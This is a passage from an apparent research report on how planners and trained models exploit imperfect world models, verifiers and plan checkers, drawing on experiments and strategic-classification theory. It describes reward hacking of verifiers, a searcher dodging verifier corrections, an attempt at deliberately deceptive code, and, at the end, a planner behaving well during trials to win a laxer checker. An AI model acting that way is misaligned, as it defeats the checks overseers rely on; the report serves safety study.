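The penalty works only if the bad plan's extra mismatch outweighs its false advantage in predicted cost. It worked on Wall, where the failing plans used larger actions than their own predicted movements supported. Success rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Stopping the search at its best iteration would have given a success rate of only 56%, and penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the cases that Tian and colleagues timed.

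The table gives the adversarial rate of each planner on its own, and its success after a full search with and without the check. DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM are the world models.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
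| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

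The check helped all seven planners that had lost many problems. It did not significantly improve the other six, and five of them did worse with it.

Replanning also limits the damage. When the agent could stop partway and plan again, CEM alone solved 88% of the Wall problems, and the check raised this only to 89%. In the released settings for replanning on Wall, each search stops after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse. An operator who accepts a whole plan in advance has no chance to replan.

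Correcting the model is the more direct repair, but Tian and colleagues first had to find out what was wrong with it. When they retrained the Wall model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell to 5% and its success rate rose to 82%, without any check.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, use the planner's own failures to correct the world model. Their planner is a neural network that learns to improve plans by practising inside a fixed world model. In the Cube task, one world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed, and the trained planner exploited this error. They ran the planner's plans in the simulator and mixed the results with the original data in equal parts. They then retrained the world model on the mixture, and retrained the planner against the new model.

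Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. An arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time because many cubes start close enough to their goals. False grasps became much rarer, but some exploitation remained. A second round of retraining helped the second model, but the first model's score fell slightly, from 93.00% to 92.75%. Sommer and Schilling say it is still unknown when exploitation will recur.

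A third approach is to search less. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on recorded movements to propose plans, improved each proposal with five gradient steps and a penalty for straying far from it, and used the world model to choose among the results. The robot solved 89% of its mazes this way, compared with 68% using the long gradient search. Two gradient steps worked better than twenty. This method works well for a robot's designer, who controls how hard the planner searches, but the operator of a plan checker may not have that control.

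### Learned verifiers under selection

Similar experiments test programs and language models that judge answers instead of physical plans. In the simplest experiments, a system generates N answers and submits one that a verifier accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the average chance of accepting a wrong answer. If that chance is 0.1%, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most one percentage point with 10 answers. With 1,000 answers, the bound rises to 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

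Even random errors in a verifier can make the chosen answers much less accurate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests a small language model on school mathematics problems. With 32 attempts per problem and a perfect verifier, 77% of the chosen answers were right. When the experimenters reversed a random 10% of the verdicts, this fell to 53%, and with 30% reversed it fell to 29%. Answers picked without any verifier were right 21% of the time.

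False acceptances matter most on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance that an attempt is right, ε is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and ρ is the share of attempts it accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then about 1% if half of all attempts are right, but about 91% if only one attempt in a thousand is right. A verifier that seems reliable on easy tasks could therefore be nearly useless on tasks where safe and useful plans are rare.

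Selection does more harm when errors are systematic. The experiments in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* use short arithmetic programs whose true quality is the share of test cases they get right. A learned verifier scores each program from its operations, without running it. When the system picked the best of 2,048 programs by running them, average quality rose from 0.08 to 0.83. When it used the learned verifier, quality peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, although the verifier's scores kept rising.

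That collapse did not recur in a larger test with preregistered predictions and about 10 billion possible programs. Quality levelled off at about 0.19 under a weak verifier, but under a stronger one it had reached 0.36 at 4,096 candidates and was still rising. The pattern was similar when language models judged code without running it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the quality achieved with the weaker judge fell from 84% to 73% of what running the tests would have achieved. With the stronger judge it fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. A better verifier seems to withstand more selection, though nobody knows how much more.

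Training a model against a verifier applies more pressure than picking from a list. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features each decision depended on. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

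One imperfect verifier checked only that the cited features were enough to settle the decision. After 150 training steps, it scored the explanations 0.94, while their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature, in one case citing eight when three determined the decision. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87. Verifiers whose scores were wrong but whose rankings were nearly right, including one that missed an access rule, did little or no harm.

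Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low. A second set of runs gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction of the difference is reasonably secure. The size of the damage did not replicate, since the verifier that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score by 0.22 in the first set of runs but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten later ones.

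### From small planners to capable ones

These experiments probably understate the danger in one way, because CEM tries 9,000 sequences of 25 actions and uses no information about the model except the costs it predicts. A planner that could read the Wall model's training data might notice the mismatch in the positions and go straight to the plans that exploit it. The experiments may overstate the danger in another way, because the models are research prototypes. A world model that experts had audited for a power grid should contain fewer errors as large as a factor of two.

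A planner's aims matter as much as its skill. CEM is meant to reach the goal, so it gains nothing from a plan that works in the world model but fails in the simulator. A more capable planner with the same aim could check the model's prediction against its own knowledge and discard the bad plan. But if it preferred the unsafe plan's real outcome, the same knowledge would help it find that plan and get it accepted. The robotics experiments didn't test a planner with that preference, so their failure rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

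A little evidence suggests that a model may need some competence before it can exploit a verifier at all. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the verifier that ignored irrelevant features did almost no damage (0.02) to one model that started with a true score of 0.67. The damage rose to 0.09 for a better-trained version that started at 0.76.

An attempt at deliberate deception in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* also failed for lack of skill. The experimenters asked a small language model to write subtly wrong code that would impress the judge, but most of the code was right. The judge made worse errors because of ordinary variation among honest attempts. Of 32 honest attempts at a problem, the most overrated one scored 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A failed attempt at deception in such a test is therefore poor evidence that a verifier is safe, even from a planner that isn't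 trying to deceive it.

Most of the repairs were tested under some further optimisation. Sommer and Schilling retrained their planner against the corrected model. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, CEM minimised the round-trip penalty along with the predicted cost. When they doubled the search to 60 iterations, success on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65%, although it barely changed on the other two tasks. The check may therefore have errors that a planner can exploit. Tian and colleagues note that attackers have bypassed earlier detectors of adversarial images by designing attacks against them, but they did not test a planner designed to defeat their check.

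*Proof-Carrying Cognition* again has the most demanding test in these studies. Three automated searchers looked for programs that a verifier would score highly. One detected each update to the verifier and moved to programs on which the verifier had not yet been corrected. When the verifier never changed, it overrated this searcher's final programs by 0.26. When the experimenters kept running some of the searcher's programs and retraining the verifier on the results, the overrating fell to 0.04. The verifier's scores became much more accurate, but the programs were still mostly wrong, as their true quality rose only from 0.21 to 0.28.

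In a smaller version of the experiment, that defence executed arithmetic programs 250 times per run. It works because executing a bad arithmetic program is harmless. A grid operator, however, could run unsafe plans only in a simulator, which might share the checker's mistakes.

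## From average accuracy to catastrophic loss

Hardt and colleagues treat wrongly passing a candidate and wrongly failing one as equally bad. But a grid operator who rejects a safe plan wastes some money, while one who accepts an unsafe plan could black out a country.

### How likely may harm be?

Suppose a plan brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it causes harm, and rejecting it brings nothing. If the probability of harm is p, accepting the plan is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is above zero when

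p < B/(B + L).

If B and L are equal, the limit is ½, and the operator should accept any plan that is more likely than not to be safe. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes the general form of this rule and gives an example in which false negatives are three times as bad as false positives, which lowers the threshold from ½ to ¼. If L is a billion times B, the limit is about one in a billion.

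Trials can't easily show that a plan is within such a limit. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of n independent trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a probability of p or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. If p is one in a billion, that is three billion trials, or 95 years at one per second. They must all be trials of the same plan, since trials of random plans are weak evidence about a plan the planner has chosen. They also can't be run in the real world, because a single failure would be the catastrophe.

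A highly accurate checker can be worse than rejecting every plan. Let B be the benefit of accepting a safe plan and L the loss from accepting an unsafe one. Suppose half of the submitted plans are safe and a checker judges 99.9% of plans correctly, but all of its mistakes are false acceptances. Its average net benefit per plan is 0.5B − 0.001L. Rejecting every plan is correct only half the time and has a net benefit of zero, but it is the better policy whenever L is more than 500 times B.

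| Loss L, in multiples of B | Highest acceptable probability of harm | Harmless trials needed | Average value of the 99.9% checker per plan, in multiples of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 11 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 2,998 | −0.5 |
| 1 million | About 1 in a million | About 3 million | About −1,000 |
| 1 billion | About 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About −1 million |

If the same checker's mistakes were all false rejections, it would yield 0.499B per plan regardless of L. Strategic error is the same in both cases. The operator therefore learns very little from a guarantee that a rule comes within some margin of the strategic maximum, since false acceptances could make up the whole margin.

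### Getting by with fewer trials

*Importance sampling* is a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition.

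Such estimates are useful because a few samples can be misleading. One model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of harmful requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. However, Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a probability near one in a billion. Their method also needs an altered model that produces the same harms as the original. If a planner's dangerous plan depends on an error nobody has thought of, the operator doesn't know what to make more common in the altered model.

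Another option is to extrapolate, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does by fitting a straight line to the most extreme scores in a test set and extending it to much larger numbers of queries. The forecasts are often accurate, but they depend on the line continuing, and the test set may be too small to show whether it does.

The operator could also rely on an argument, such as a proof that the plan is safe according to the world model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

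P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report gives the risk of catastrophe as one in a billion, which is the operator's limit. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the limit. A planner that looks for the flaw can make a flawed argument more likely to lead to catastrophe. If that happened half the time, the overall risk would be one in 2,000.

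Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into those in its theory, its model and its calculations, and suggest one in a thousand as a plausible error rate for each simple calculation. Machine-checked proofs remove nearly all calculation errors, but the theory and the model can still be wrong. A second, independent argument reduces the remaining risk.

### Reweighting the errors

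In principle, a designer can handle a large finite loss by counting each false acceptance as L/B errors and looking for the rule with the lowest weighted total. Strategic classification allows such weights, and *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives false acceptances and false rejections separate penalties. In ordinary classification, *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) finds that reweighted logistic regression gains more over the standard version as the losses become more unequal.

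Suppose the Jury of the pass-mark example doesn't know exactly how far candidates can raise their scores. She knows only that the reach R is the same for everyone and is equally likely to be anything from 15 to 25 points. If she sets the mark x points above 50, she wrongly passes some candidates when R is above x and wrongly fails some when R is below x. Raising the mark slightly helps as long as L times the chance of the first mistake exceeds B times the chance of the second. The best mark therefore satisfies

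P(R > x) = B/(B + L),

which is the acceptance limit again. With equal losses, the best mark is 70. If L is 9 times B, it is 74, and if L is a billion times B, it is only a hair below 75. At 75, Jury fails a tenth of the qualified candidates on average, which is a modest price for avoiding a disaster.

But the share of qualified candidates she fails is modest only because nobody can gain more than 25 points. If R instead follows a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, the pass mark rises to 82 and she fails 24% of the qualified candidates on average. If R has the same centre and scale but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often, no available pass mark is high enough and she has to fail everyone.

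So reweighting requires knowledge of events as rare as one in a billion. Jury can't get that knowledge from a moderate number of examples, because putting a weight of a billion on false acceptances changes nothing if her data contains none.

### When the average loss is no guide

Some losses have no finite average. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/xᵃ for every x above 1. The average loss is a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, so it is 2 when a = 2 and 11 when a = 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because rare enormous losses contribute more than any finite amount. A rule that compares average benefits and losses would then reject the plan however large its finite benefit. It also couldn't rank two such plans, even if one were a million times less likely to cause a loss. If a plan's possible gains are just as extreme, its average value is undefined.

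Even a finite average can be impossible to estimate. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a proof that uses outcomes which are almost always zero but occasionally very large. A sample will often contain only zeros, and then no method can determine how large the rare outcome is or whether it is good or bad. Suppose a plan has a one in ten million chance of losing a billion times B. Its average loss is 100B, but about 90% of the time a million trials will produce no losses, the same result as for a perfectly safe plan.

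More data helps only slowly when losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning roughly that the chance of an extreme loss falls more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. If the variance is finite, four times as much data halves the error of a good estimate. In the example with a = 1.1, the variance is infinite, and the bounds that Lugosi and Mendelson report imply that halving the error takes at least 2,000 times as much data.

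### Conditional value at risk

Banks and insurers often use measures that concentrate on bad outcomes. The *value at risk* at level α is the loss that a plan stays within with probability α. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, define it as

CVaR = v + E[max(0, X − v)]/(1 − α),

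where X is the loss and v is the value at risk. If one plan always loses 1 and another loses 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, both lose 1 on average. At the 99% level, the CVaR is 1 for the first plan and 100 for the second. The value at risk of the second plan is zero, because it ignores how bad the worst 1% of cases are.

CVaR lies between the average, at α = 0, and the worst case, as α approaches 1. The operator has to choose α carefully, because even the 99% level ranks rare all-or-nothing catastrophes exactly as the average does. If a plan loses L with a probability p below 1% and otherwise loses nothing, its CVaR at that level is 100pL, or 100 times its average loss. For CVaR to count a one-in-a-billion catastrophe at its full loss, the operator would need a level of around 99.9999999%.

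Estimating CVaR at level α takes a great deal of data, because only the worst 1 − α of the sample shows how bad the worst cases are. When the variance is finite, Prashanth and colleagues bound the probability of an error larger than ε by 8 exp(−cn(1 − α)²ε²), where n is the number of samples and c depends on the distribution. Keeping the same bound takes 25 times as many samples at the 99% level as at the 95% level, and 10¹⁴ times as many at 99.9999999% as at 99%. Because this is only an upper bound, fewer samples may be enough. The requirement grows even faster when the variance is infinite, and CVaR is itself infinite when the average loss is.

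*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) shows how to keep CVaR and similar measures below a chosen limit, with guarantees that hold for finite samples and require no assumptions about the language model. This is an advance on controlling an average. But such methods rely on calibration cases that resemble the cases they are later used on, and a planner can choose a plan that doesn't resemble the calibration cases.

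### Passing a high mark

Extreme errors in the checker's score are a different problem from extreme losses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They ask what happens to V as U becomes very high.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a learned *reward model*. A penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. They prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 increases the average score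 by about 15, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the high scores come from errors in the reward model, the new model's true value can be no better than the original's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty instead makes the true value grow without limit.

A pass/fail checker accepts whatever scores above a mark, so another of their models fits it better. They take the average true value of everything with a score of at least t, and let t grow. Two theorems describe the result when X and V are independent and V has a finite average:

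- If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average of V among accepted plans falls back to its average among all plans. The precise condition on X is that it is *subexponential*: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
- If the tail of X is light enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero, and V has no upper limit, the average of V among accepted plans grows without limit.

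To see why, suppose half of all plans are safe, with V = 1, and half are unsafe, with V = −1. To reach a mark of t, a safe plan needs an error of at least t − 1 and an unsafe plan needs one of at least t + 1. The odds that an accepted plan is safe are the probability of the first error divided by the probability of the second. The table shows, for three kinds of error, what share of accepted plans are safe.

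| Mark t | Standard normal error | Exponential error, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ | Heavy-tailed error, P(X > x) = 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 88% | 80% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 60% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 88% | 51% |

With normal errors, raising the mark makes the extra 2 points of error that an unsafe plan needs ever less likely. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a very high score is almost no evidence of safety, and raising the mark makes the checker worse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for any bounded true value with independent errors. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with exponential tails and returns to the average with heavy tails.

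Under the heavy-tailed theorem, accepted plans become no better on average than plans chosen at random. This doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe, because if random plans are harmless, the checker is merely useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this kind of outcome a weak Goodhart's law, in contrast to a strong one, where pursuing the measure damages the goal. The theorem also covers only the average of the accepted plans, and a planner that picks its favourite among them could do much worse or much better than that average.

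### When errors depend on the plan

Treating a plan checker's errors as independent of the plan's danger is a strong assumption. The power-grid checker leaves out the backup relays, so its errors are largest for plans that switch them off, and those plans are dangerous.

If the error is not independent of the true goal, the goal can fall below its average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is never negative and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low. As the score rises, the goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

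Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value. Yet very high scores nearly always come from the range with errors, so the average true value at those scores falls back to zero. Gui and colleagues show that when normal errors vary more at some true values than at others, extreme scores come mostly from whichever true value has the most variable errors. If that value is bad, selecting for the highest score becomes worse than choosing at random.

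Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same effect when a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are normal with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

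n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the right answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this is about 3,000 answers. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 2 reduces it to about 7.

With the same numbers, an operator who raises the pass mark as a precaution can end up accepting almost only unsafe plans. Suppose safe and unsafe plans are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe plans, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for unsafe plans. With a pass mark of 2, 76% of the accepted plans are safe. That share falls to 50% with a mark of 4 and to 2% with a mark of 6. This happens even though neither distribution is heavy-tailed and safe plans usually score higher.

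### What the tails of reward models look like

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They noted that this suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and that the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

Gui and colleagues' newer measurements are more direct, because they compare scores with whether the answers were right. The researchers studied 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were right at least as often as answers in general. The other six combinations were all in code generation, where picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points with one reward model and by 8 points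 with another, 340-billion-parameter model.

Starling-7B, one of the models that failed on code, belongs to the family whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed. In general, the shape of the score distribution was a poor warning sign. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of candidates would help, the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing. The share of right answers among the top scores predicted it very well, as did a simple measure of how often the model ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

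These results are reassuring about current reward models under light selection. But Gui and colleagues prove that selecting among N candidates reveals almost nothing about a defect confined to a share of the scores much smaller than 1/N, so sampling thirty-two answers to each question can't show what happens in the top billionth of scores.

### Limiting the loss

The operator can avoid much of this problem by limiting what a plan may affect. If a plan controls a single district behind circuit breakers that it can't override, the largest loss might be 1,000 times the benefit instead of a billion times. The acceptable probability of harm then rises to about one in a thousand, and 3,000 harmless trials are enough. Capping the loss also makes its average and variance finite, whatever its distribution was before.

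This is probably the most practical response to catastrophic stakes, but it helps only if the limit reduces the loss by more than it reduces the benefit. Dividing a national plan into a thousand local ones gains nothing if each has a thousandth of the benefit and a thousandth of the loss. Dividing the plan for a power grid helps because a local fault that can't spread does far less damage than one that can. The operator must also be sure that the breakers work and that many local plans can't fail together, and her argument for this may also be flawed.

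The limit has to be on the loss itself. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding a reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can cause other problems. If the designers of a stock-trading agent clip its rewards to a fixed range, the agent gets the same reward whether it loses slightly more than the limit or everything, so it has no incentive to avoid the larger loss.

### The cost of rejecting plans

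A very strict checker also does harm. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that when an institution makes its rule more accurate against gaming, the people it judges bear a greater burden, which can fall mostly on disadvantaged groups. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds a similar trade-off when systems choose among generated answers, since cautious selection rules can miss the best ones. Its method estimates the distribution of scores for each question and uses it to decide how cautious to be. This did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

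For catastrophic risks, the main cost of rejection may be that doing nothing is dangerous too. The acceptance rule assumed that rejecting a plan brings no risk. If the same catastrophe would happen with probability q when the operator rejects the plan, she should accept when

p < (B + qL)/(B + L).

Suppose L is a billion times B and the grid already has a one in a million chance of collapsing. The limit is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than before. A plan that slightly lowers the risk of collapse is worth accepting even though its risk is far above the original limit. But the operator needs her own estimate of q, because a planner that wants its plan accepted has a reason to exaggerate the danger of rejecting it.

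## Repeated checking, secret rules and random rules

So far in this report, the operator has had to choose a checker before seeing how the planner responds to it. In much of the theory, Jury instead publishes a rule, watches how people respond and revises the rule over many rounds, so she can start out knowing very little about them. An operator might improve a plan checker in the same way, and might also try to keep the planner from knowing exactly what the checker will accept.

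### Stackelberg regret and mistake bounds

A designer's *regret* is her total loss over all the rounds minus the total loss of the best single rule she could have used throughout. When agents are strategic, the second total depends on how she calculates it. In the original pass-mark example, announcing a mark of 50 led to an error of 20%, and announcing 70 led to none. But if Jury announces 50 and then tests 70 on the scores she collected, the mark of 70 also gets 20% wrong, because the qualified candidates between 50 and 70 had no reason to raise their scores to 70.

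*Stackelberg regret* therefore lets people respond afresh to each rule. Let hₜ be the rule in round t, and let ℓₜ(h) be the loss from using rule h in that round after the person has responded to h. The regret over T rounds is

ℓ₁(h₁) + … + ℓ_T(h_T) − min over h of [ℓ₁(h) + … + ℓ_T(h)].

Jury's regret grows by 0.2 each round while she keeps the mark at 50. A method succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average loss then approaches that of the best rule.

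*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who knows neither people's true features nor how hard it is for them to change those features. In each round she publishes a linear rule, sees the features one person presents, and learns that person's true label. Only unqualified people are strategic. She can calculate how to adjust the rule after seeing a qualified person, but not after an unqualified one, because she doesn't know how that person would have responded to a different rule. She therefore keeps nudging the rule in random directions and uses the resulting losses as a guide. If a constant share of people are strategic and there are d features, her regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √d × T^(3/4). Halving this bound on her average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times if nobody is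 strategic.

The theorem requires every change to have a cost that grows faster than in proportion to the size of the change. In this model, people want the highest score they can get. Dong and colleagues point out that if people can raise their score by changing some feature at no cost, they have no best response, because they can always raise it further. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planner that can rewrite part of its plan at no cost.

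A *mistake bound* is stricter than a regret bound. It applies when some candidate rule would make no errors, and it limits the total number of mistakes however many rounds there are. Such bounds are easy to get without strategic behaviour. The designer follows the majority of the candidate rules and, after each mistake, discards the rules that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with 1,000 candidates she makes at most nine mistakes.

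*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows how this method fails when people are strategic. Suppose a person at a central point can present any of ten outer points instead, and each of ten candidate rules accepts a different outer point and nothing else. No point gets more than one vote, so the majority rejects everyone, including a qualified person at the centre. But each of the ten rules would have let this person in, at the outer point it accepts. The designer therefore can't discard any of them, and if such a person arrives in every round, she repeats the mistake forever.

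Their solution is to accept a point on a minority vote. Let N be the number of candidate rules and Δ the largest number of alternatives that anyone can present. The designer accepts any point that at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept. Each mistake then eliminates at least that share of the rules, so she makes at most

(Δ + 2) ln N

mistakes. With ten alternatives and 1,000 rules, that is 82 mistakes instead of nine. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always do better than Δ − 1 mistakes. If even the best rule makes M mistakes, their method makes at most e(Δ + 2)(ln N + M), so strategic behaviour can multiply the errors by a factor of about Δ.

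Randomisation removes that factor. The designer draws a rule at random in each round and reveals it before the person responds. The best method of this kind, from *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, has a regret of at most a constant times √(T ln N), which is as good as when people don't behave strategically. The same paper proves that even with randomisation and a perfect rule among the N, a designer may have to make a number of mistakes proportional to N or √T, whichever is smaller.

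Both papers assume that the designer knows which features each person could present. If she doesn't, earlier work shows that the number of mistakes she makes may have to grow in proportion to N. Ahmadi and colleagues let her use a list that includes some impossible changes, as long as it leaves out no possible ones, but a longer list means a larger Δ. If anyone can present anything, another of their bounds falls to a single mistake, but this is little help to the designer because a perfect rule then exists only if everyone deserves the same decision.

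Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, prove finite mistake bounds for linear rules when people can change their features by any amount. The bounds require a gap between the true features of qualified and unqualified people, and a known, positive cost per unit of change, so they don't cover free changes either.

### Paying for information with false acceptances

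In the example with ten outer points, a designer can rule out a candidate rule only by accepting an unqualified person at the point that rule accepts. For this reason, Ahmadi and colleagues lower the voting threshold so that the designer makes more false acceptances and learns from them.

Their randomised methods accept everyone in some randomly chosen rounds. A person who is certain to be accepted has no reason to change their features, so the designer sees the true ones and can work out how every candidate rule would have treated that person. The newer method also learns from rejections, because people change their features only when this gets them accepted, so a rejected person's features are true. It still accepts everyone in a share √(ln N/T) of the rounds, which is about 263 rounds with N = 1,000 candidate rules and T = 10,000 rounds. A designer who uses only the candidate rules, and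 so never accepts everyone, may have to make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

A bank can accept a few hundred bad loans while it learns a good lending rule. But if a false acceptance can be catastrophic and irreversible, a bound of k mistakes guarantees safety only when k is zero. The bound limits the number of mistakes but doesn't restrict their kind or timing. In the case Ahmadi and colleagues use for their lower bound, the designer is wrong in each of the first Δ − 1 rounds.

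Learning is easier for a plan checker in one respect, because the operator carries out the plan she sees. No true features are hidden from her, so ordinary majority voting works again. If one of 1,000 candidate checkers is exactly right about every plan, she makes at most nine mistakes, even if the planner knows how she votes. She can instead avoid ever accepting an unsafe plan by accepting only plans that every checker not yet proved wrong accepts, since the right checker is always among them. Each time she finds out that she rejected a safe plan, she can discard at least one checker, so this happens at most 999 times.

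To avoid false acceptances, she must tolerate up to 999 false rejections instead of nine mistakes of either kind. She also needs a way to learn that a rejected plan was safe, and one of the candidates must be right about every plan the planner could write.

### Trials where mistakes are cheap

The learning methods are much more useful where mistakes do no lasting damage. An operator could run them in a simulator, or on a small network that she can restore after a failure. Eighty-two failures there might be acceptable if they produced a good checker.

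Suppose the trial tasks are a random sample of the tasks that the planner will face later. If the operator makes at most k mistakes in T rounds and then picks one of the trial's rules at random, that rule's expected error is at most k/T. With 82 mistakes in 82,000 rounds, this bound is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a billion with the same 82 mistakes would take 82 billion rounds.

The trial must also show the operator the correct label after each round, as the theory assumes. If the simulator left out the backup relays, the operator would learn to accept plans that switch them off.

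The planner must also behave the same way after the trial as during it. A mistake bound doesn't tell the operator when she has finished learning, because the remaining mistakes can come at any time. If the planner submits only safe plans during the trial, and the operator's checker accepts them, no candidate is ever shown to be wrong. The operator may then make no mistakes in 10,000 rounds and still make all 82 mistakes the bound allows later. Most of the theory rules out such behaviour by the planner by assuming that each person cares only about the current round.

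### Patient agents

A planner that cares about later rounds may behave well now to get a more lenient checker. Suppose the operator relaxes the checker after 100 rounds of safe submissions. Behaving well lowers the planner's payoff by 1 per round, and the relaxed checker would then raise it by 3 per round forever. If each round is worth γ times as much to the planner as the one before, waiting is worthwhile when 3γ^100 is greater than 1 − γ^100, which means γ is above about 0.986.

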